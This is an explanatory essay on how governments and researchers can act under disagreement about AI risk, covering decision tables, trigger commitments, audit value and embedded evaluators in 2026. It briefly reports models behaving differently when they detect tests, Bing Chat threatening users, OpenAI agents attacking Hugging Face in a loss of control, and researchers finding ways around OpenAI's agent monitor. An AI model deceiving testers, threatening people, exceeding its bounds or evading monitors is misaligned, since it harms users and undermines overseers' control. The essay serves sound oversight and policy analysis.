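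Narayanan and Kapoor reply that they want governments to prepare, not relax, by building resilience (the ability to limit harm when something unexpected happens) and being ready to change course. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, they go further and argue that governments that don't invest heavily in resilience will be forced into extraordinary measures that are more onerous and less effective.

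They also say that governments have been reluctant to do this partly because resilience depends on ordinary policymaking, which the US federal government is bad at. That weakens their reply, because a plan protects nobody if governments don't carry it out. Some of their proposals would also be hard to reverse, such as releasing open models, which they concede might make a superintelligence harder to control. They say that if they are wrong, they are more likely to be wrong about everything than slightly wrong, so a government that had relied entirely on their view would have a lot to change at once.

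#### One route to catastrophe

Researchers can also agree that catastrophe is possible but prepare for only one kind. Narayanan and Kapoor say that AI safety research concentrates on what models can do and neglects what happens after someone uses them. For example, researchers know very little about how criminals use AI. The AI Incident Database takes its cases from news reports, so a rise in recorded incidents could reflect more harm or only more press coverage. Defences designed for one danger can also increase another. If developers train models to refuse to look for flaws in important software, the people defending that software lose a useful tool, while determined attackers can train their own models.

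Supporters of the work on models reply that other defences may be useless against a system clever enough to get around them. Lifland thinks even human supervision of AI will be brief, because AI will soon supervise AI better than people can. On that view, it makes sense to work first on giving AI the right goals and understanding what happens inside it. But this work could succeed completely and still not prevent gradual disempowerment, in which no AI system has to seize power. Likewise, studying only disempowerment would not help defend against an engineered virus.

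The 2021 survey of safety and governance researchers is weak evidence, but it doesn't support putting all of the field's effort into one scenario. Narayanan and Kapoor say compromise is healthy in research funding, and they ask for more money for the questions they think researchers have neglected.

### Forecasts that help to come true

A forecast of an AI arms race might help cause one, just as a rumour that a bank is about to fail can make it fail because people rush to withdraw their money. If American officials expect China to race, they may speed up their own programme, and Chinese officials who see this may speed up theirs.

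Suppose the chance of a race is 20 percent if governments think one is impossible, and rises by half a percentage point for every percentage point of probability they give it. If a respected forecaster publishes an estimate of 40 percent and everyone believes her, the chance of a race becomes 20 + 0.5 × 40, or 40 percent. Her forecast is accurate, but because governments believed it, a race is twice as likely as it would be if they thought one was impossible.

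Narayanan and Kapoor nearly make this argument when they say that restricting powerful AI to a few organisations could increase the dangers it is meant to prevent. They also call their own account "as much a prescription as a prediction", because people's choices could still lead to very different futures, including the one in *AI 2027*. Their forecast could also affect events. They report that hype had made people in charge of AI strategy in various industries doubt their cautious plans, and that the essay gave these people a framework that supported those plans. If many companies adopt AI more slowly because they have read that adoption is slow, the forecast will have helped cause the slow adoption it predicted.

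A forecast can also prompt people to prevent what it predicts. Three of FRI's concerned participants became less worried once politicians and the public took notice of AI risk. An alarming forecast may look foolish afterwards because it led to better precautions.

All of this is plausible, but nobody in these debates has shown that a forecast changed the course of AI. The reports of executives' praise are anecdotes from the people who wrote the essay being praised. A proper test would identify important decisions that officials or companies would have made differently without a forecast. Until someone does that, a forecaster should be careful about counting an arms race as a success for *AI 2027*, and should first ask how likely a race was among governments that had read it.

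### Why someone has to commit

Specialised work requires assumptions. A researcher designing controls for an AI system far more capable than people has to assume that someone will build one. An economist studying how hospitals adopt AI over 20 years has to assume that hospitals will still be making such decisions. If each spent half the week preparing for the other's scenario, both would probably learn less. Research also produces better evidence, so someone has to choose a project before the evidence can justify it.

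A field can divide its work between scenarios even if each researcher commits to only one. Suppose a catastrophe would come by one of two routes, with a 60 percent chance of the first and a 40 percent chance of the second, and 100 researchers could work on defences. The first 50 people to work on either defence give it a 40 percent chance of success, and another 50 would add only 10 percentage points, because they would mostly repeat what the others had tried. If all 100 work on the first route, the chance of having a working defence against whichever catastrophe comes is 0.6 × 0.5, or 30 percent. If they split evenly, it rises to 0.6 × 0.4 + 0.4 × 0.4, or 40 percent, even though half of them are working on the less likely route.

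In 1990 the philosopher Philip Kitcher made a similar argument about science in general. But researchers won't split up well on their own if they all use the same odds and pick the likelier route. Some have to disagree with the majority, or a funder has to pay them to work as if they did. It also helps if researchers can say they work on a danger because few others do, without having to claim that it is the most likely one.

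Specialists shouldn't be the only judges of how likely their own scenario is, since they have spent years explaining how it could happen and their jobs may depend on it. The Iraq analysts were specialists too, and the agencies could have left most of them working on the assumption that Iraq was hiding weapons while paying a few to assume the weapons were gone.

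## How can people act before the question is settled?

Forecasters can postpone judgement until better evidence arrives, but a government that waits has also made a choice. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) call this the evidence dilemma in *International AI Safety Report 2026*. AI changes quickly, while evidence about its effects takes time to collect and assess. Acting too early may introduce useless or even harmful rules, but waiting for conclusive evidence may leave people exposed to serious harm. Testing before release has also become less reliable, because models now more often behave differently when they detect a test.

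### How much evidence should a policy need?

Narayanan and Kapoor argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* that a government must be able to explain its policies to the public. They appeal to the liberal democratic principle that the state shouldn't limit people's freedom because of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. The explanation matters most when a policy's burdens are heavy and fall unevenly. A ban on open models, for example, would mainly hurt the people and companies who benefit from them, and Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that a government could persuade them to make this sacrifice for a speculative risk. If the government cited a forecaster's estimate of 10 percent, it would also have to explain where that estimate came from.

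Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, warn that a high standard of evidence can make the evidence harder to get. Companies choose what to disclose. After Microsoft's Bing Chat threatened some users in 2023, Microsoft fixed the problem but never published a report on the cause. Other dangers have no precedent. The space shuttle Challenger had flown nine times before it exploded in 1986, and those successes made engineers more willing to neglect warnings. A government that acts only on existing evidence will tend to overlook what companies don't disclose and what hasn't happened yet.

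Casper and his colleagues also compare calls for more evidence about AI with the tobacco industry's tactics in the 1960s. The comparison is somewhat unfair. By 1965 the US Surgeon General had already concluded that smoking causes lung cancer, so the demand for more proof was mostly an excuse. The evidence about AI catastrophe is thin, though, and many people who ask for more of it are sincere.

Casper and colleagues' distinction between two kinds of regulation is more persuasive. Substantive regulation limits what developers may do, and process regulation limits how they do it. For food, a ban on an ingredient is substantive, while a rule that packets must list nutrition facts concerns process. A lack of evidence can be a good reason to delay a ban, but not to delay a label, because the label gives people information they lack. Casper and colleagues list 15 process rules for AI, including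 requirements that developers register their most advanced models and report serious incidents. Companies might object that this information could lead to stricter rules later, but officials would then be acting on evidence, as the companies had asked them to.

This removes much of the conflict with Narayanan and Kapoor, who object mainly to costly restrictions. A government can justify incident reports without claiming to know the probability of extinction. Uuk and colleagues add that regulators shouldn't expect equally mature evidence for every risk, since loss of control is harder to study than dangers with simpler causes, even if it is just as serious. People could use that argument to excuse weak evidence for almost any alarming claim, so it makes sense for a government to demand more evidence the more a measure costs and the harder it is to reverse.

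Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that governments should choose policies that suit a range of risk estimates and do more good than harm even if the risk is negligible. A reader commented on their essay that the risk could also be high, so a good policy should help in that case too. The reader is right, because a policy that helps when the risk is negligible could still be nearly useless if AI progress accelerates rapidly.

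Another reader pointed out that an official needs to know how much a policy would change the risk. If astronomers were certain we could deflect any asteroid, they would put the chance of a deadly impact near zero, but the low estimate would be no reason to cancel the deflection programme.

### Losses and regrets

A decision table shows how each policy would do in each scenario. The losses in this one are invented and include both the harm from AI and the cost of the policy. Higher numbers are worse. Regret is how much worse the chosen policy does than the best policy for the scenario that comes true.

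| Policy | Loss under rapid acceleration | Loss under gradual diffusion | Regret under rapid acceleration | Regret under gradual diffusion | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restrict AI development | 20 | 50 | 0 | 40 | 40 |
| Monitor it closely | 40 | 15 | 20 | 5 | 20 |
| Do nothing | 100 | 10 | 80 | 0 | 80 |

Under rapid acceleration, the best choice is to restrict, with a loss of 20. Monitoring has a loss of 40, so its regret is 20. Under gradual diffusion, the best choice is to do nothing, with a loss of 10. Monitoring has a loss of 15, so its regret is 5. Monitoring therefore has the smallest maximum regret, 20, compared with 40 for restricting and 80 for doing nothing, even though it isn't the best choice in either scenario.

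That calculation uses no probabilities. If p is the probability of rapid acceleration and these are the only two scenarios, the expected losses are:

- Restrict: 20p + 50(1 − p) = 50 − 30p
- Monitor: 40p + 15(1 − p) = 15 + 25p
- Do nothing: 100p + 10(1 − p) = 10 + 90p

If p is the probability of rapid acceleration, monitoring beats doing nothing when 15 + 25p is less than 10 + 90p, so p must be above 5/65, or about 8 percent. Monitoring beats restricting when 15 + 25p is less than 50 − 30p, so p must be below 35/55, or about 64 percent. Someone who is sure only that p is between 10 and 60 percent therefore knows enough to choose monitoring.

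After updating, the woman, her brother and their friend put p between 40 and 71 percent. Monitoring has the lowest expected loss over most of that range. Even at 71 percent, its expected loss is only about 4 higher than that of restricting.

The result depends on the invented losses, though. Suppose the warning signs of rapid acceleration come so late that monitoring has a loss of 70 in that scenario instead of 40. Monitoring's largest regret then rises to 50, and restricting now has the smallest maximum regret. Monitoring still has the lowest expected loss if p is between about 14 and 41 percent, so the two methods can disagree. If that loss is 90, monitoring isn't better than both alternatives at any probability.

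Enormous possible losses can make their probability almost irrelevant to a decision. Narayanan and Kapoor warn that even a 1 percent risk to billions of lives would seem to justify drastic measures such as stopping AI development. If, under rapid acceleration, doing nothing led to a loss of a million and monitoring led to a loss of half a million, restricting would have the lowest expected loss whenever the probability of rapid acceleration was above about 0.007 percent. No forecaster can reliably tell 0.007 percent from zero, so the assumed size of the loss would in effect determine the policy.

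The table also leaves out futures that fit neither scenario. The brother initially gave these a 92 percent chance, so he would need a third column, and his answer would depend mostly on its numbers.

### Testing a policy in many futures

Researchers at RAND, an American policy research organisation, developed robust decision making for problems with too many possible futures to list in a small table. Robert Lempert, Steven Popper and Steven Bankes described it in *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years* (2003). Analysts start with a proposed policy and use a computer model to test it under hundreds or thousands of assumptions. They look for what the failures have in common, revise the policy and test it again. Analysts usually agree on a forecast before looking for the best policy, but this method doesn't require them to. People who disagree about the forecast may still agree on a policy that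 does reasonably well in most of the futures.

RAND used the method with a water agency in Southern California. The agency's plan did badly mainly in futures that combined less rain, a larger loss of imported water and less rain soaking into the ground. The agency could start looking for additions to the plan that would help in those conditions without knowing how likely that combination was.

For example, suppose a government plans to monitor AI companies and pass emergency laws if it sees signs of rapid acceleration, a response that would take 36 months. Analysts test the plan against warning times of 6, 12, 18, 24, 30 and 36 months, and for each they consider one future in which the leading company publishes the signs and one in which it hides them. The plan works in only one of these 12 futures, where the company publishes the signs 36 months ahead. If the government passes the laws and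 trains inspectors in advance, it can respond in 12 months, and the plan works in five futures. If outside evaluators can also find the signs that the company hides, it works in ten. The other two futures give only six months of warning, so the government would need a precaution that was already in force.

Nobody knows whether the 12 futures are equally likely, so the plan working in ten of them doesn't mean it has an 83 percent chance of working. The analysts can also find only the failures that their model can represent. Water planners have good models of rivers and demand, but no comparable models exist for AI. The method is therefore more useful for finding weaknesses in an AI policy than for showing that it is safe.

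### Measures that both sides support

Some measures have already passed an informal test of this kind, because people who expect very different futures support them. In the joint statement published by Asterisk, the authors of *AI 2027* and *AI as Normal Technology* agreed on these:

- Researchers should work on alignment, which means training AI to act as people intend, but nobody should rely on it as the only defence. People should treat every AI system as possibly misaligned and limit its power accordingly.
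- Current AI systems should not have autonomous control over critical systems such as data centres, nuclear weapons or government decisions.
- Developers should have to disclose their safety measures and should explain in detail why they believe their systems are safe. Independent auditors should examine systems during training and at the end of it.
- Whistleblowers need stronger protection, and independent safety researchers need safe harbours, which protect them from punishment for their work.
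- Governments should build enough technical expertise to follow the industry and help evaluate its models.
- It is generally good for AI products to spread through the economy, though not as fast as possible and into everything.
- Governments should watch for rapid improvement of AI in secret. Companies should quickly publish information about capabilities, safety methods and incidents.

The two teams agree only until AI becomes much more capable than people. They disagree about whether other controls would still work then, so only *AI 2027* treats alignment as essential. It also says that handing important decisions to AI might eventually make sense, after rigorous proof that the AI is safe.

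Most of the measures on the list belong in the "monitor" row of the decision table. The list doesn't include licences, limits on training or a pause. A government could adopt every measure and still not know what to do if its monitors found that AI research was accelerating sharply.

### Promises with a trigger

People can choose their response in advance. A company might promise to tighten security and monitor users more closely if its model can give beginners meaningful help with making biological weapons. The previous edition of the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) suggests that such commitments may ease the evidence dilemma. People who disagree about the danger may find them easier to accept, because someone who thinks the model will never reach that point expects to have to do little. By the end of 2025, 12 companies had published safety frameworks, many of which contain promises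 like this. Several of those companies strengthened their safeguards that year because they couldn't rule out that a new model had reached a threshold.

When the dangerous event is rare, most alarms can be false. Suppose 10 of the next 100 models are dangerous, and a test flags 9 of them but also 18 of the 90 safe ones. Only 9 of the 27 flagged models are dangerous. The first response should therefore be easy to reverse, such as a short delay for closer testing. Stricter measures can follow if those tests confirm the danger.

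Companies also usually decide for themselves whether they have reached a threshold. METR reviewed the part of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report on AI research and found that the report didn't adequately support its conclusion. Bengio and colleagues write that the frameworks typically lack explicit numerical limits on risk like those used in aviation or nuclear power, and that outsiders have rarely checked whether companies comply. They also cite a study that found companies had kept earlier voluntary promises unevenly.

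A company can also change its promise. Anthropic had pledged to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, but it dropped that pledge in a new version of its Responsible Scaling Policy in February 2026. Semafor reported that Anthropic would no longer pause if it didn't have a significant lead over a competitor. A reasonable argument for this change is that a company that pauses alone may just let a less careful rival overtake it. But if three leading companies adopt the same rule and are only a few months apart, none has a significant lead, so none will pause, whatever their test results.

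A trigger that applied to every company at once would avoid this problem. Governments could set one by law and let someone outside the companies decide whether it has been met. Governments could still repeal the law, but they would have to do so in public.

### When evidence is worth buying

Audits take up researchers' time, delay products and may expose trade secrets. The adversarial collaboration measured the value of information by how much an answer would change someone's beliefs. But for someone choosing a policy, evidence is useful only if at least one possible result would change their choice.

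A proposed audit of an AI company has a 70 percent chance of reporting acceleration if the rapid scenario is true and a 20 percent chance if the gradual one is. The woman's original odds of 3 to 1 for gradual diffusion give p = 25 percent. A report of acceleration would raise p to 54 percent, and a report of no acceleration would lower it to 11 percent. Under the original decision table, monitoring is the best choice whenever p is between 8 and 64 percent, so she would choose it either way. The audit would therefore have no value for this decision, even though it would change her estimate a lot.

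A colleague who thinks the scenarios equally likely should buy the same audit if it costs less than about 3.5 on the table's scale. If the audit reports acceleration, p rises to 78 percent, and switching from monitoring to restricting lowers the expected loss from 34.4 to 26.7. He expects such a report 45 percent of the time, so the audit is worth about 0.45 × (34.4 − 26.7), or 3.5.

These calculations cover only one decision, but auditors may also find a flaw that the company can fix, or produce evidence that helps with later decisions. Casper and his colleagues add that companies have a reason to behave better if courts and the public can read their safety records. But gathering evidence can be risky. OpenAI (2026) disclosed in August that its models had acted beyond the intended boundaries in tests run by two outside partners. In tests of this kind, testers sometimes lower a model's safeguards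 to measure what it can do.

The value of an audit also depends on who controls the report. Suppose evaluators find a serious flaw 80 percent of the time when one exists and never report one that doesn't. If they can publish freely, a clean report has a likelihood ratio of 0.2, so it cuts the odds of a flaw to a fifth of what they were. If the company can suppress half of the bad findings, a clean report appears 60 percent of the time when there is a flaw, so it cuts the odds only to three-fifths. Letting evaluators say that the company removed something important can restore some of the lost value.

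### What was in place by late 2026

A few governments have begun to require evidence. Bengio and colleagues describe the European Union's code of practice, which covers risk assessment and serious incidents for the most advanced models, and a California law on safety frameworks and incident reports. They thought it was too early to judge the effects of these rules. Incident reports could add a lot of evidence. When California sued OpenAI in November 2026, the state's attorney general said that the July attack by OpenAI's agents on the AI company Hugging Face was one of 80 incidents that showed a loss of control, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. If he is right, the public learns very little from the few cases that become famous.

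In the United States, most outside review was still voluntary. At the end of September 2026, executives of six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, signed a White House document promising to work with an independent auditor or evaluator. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) quotes a researcher who says it is very difficult to ensure that test results are informative outside the test setting. Embedded evaluators, who work inside a company, may partly overcome this problem because they can also study how the company trains and uses its models.

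METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) assessed the risk from AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. The report states that the companies' redactions removed nothing important to its conclusions, apart from the exceptions it points out. Redactions therefore don't have to ruin an assessment, but they did weaken METR's later finding that Anthropic's progress had about doubled.

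The companies and the evaluators argued over who would control publication. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* reports, citing unnamed sources, that Anthropic and OpenAI were still seeking strict editorial control on October 5. On October 15 Anthropic announced that six METR employees had office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as its own risk assessment teams, but no access to customer data or the design of its models. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that Anthropic can't veto METR's findings but can require narrow redactions, which METR may question in public. Evaluators with the lowest level of access need Anthropic's approval to publish.

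An evaluator's independence also depends on its financial ties. Anthropic's first embedded evaluator was Faculty, which belongs to Accenture, a consulting firm that already ran a joint business group with Anthropic. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* mentions an open letter in which a group of evaluators argued that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the companies they assess.

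In November, OpenAI signed agreements with the evaluators METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Apollo will have six people at OpenAI for four months to examine whether OpenAI's models could secretly work against their developers' intentions, and whether the company would notice. Zvi explains in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that OpenAI may ask for redactions to protect confidential information, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish what it learns from talking to employees unless OpenAI confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may say so.

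These terms fall short of the "employee-like access" that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports Sydney Von Arx, who founded an AI safety group, as saying that no evaluator can read the company's internal messages and that only two of the four seem able to talk to employees. OpenAI replied that there are no standards yet for embedded evaluation and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

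Outside investigators also need enough time inside a company. Those who examined the Hugging Face attack had only six days on site. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that they had so much material to review that they left much of the analysis to AI agents, whose results were often wrong or overconfident. Later, one employee of METR and one of Redwood Research, another safety organisation, spent three weeks testing the system OpenAI uses to monitor its own agents, and found several new ways to get around it.
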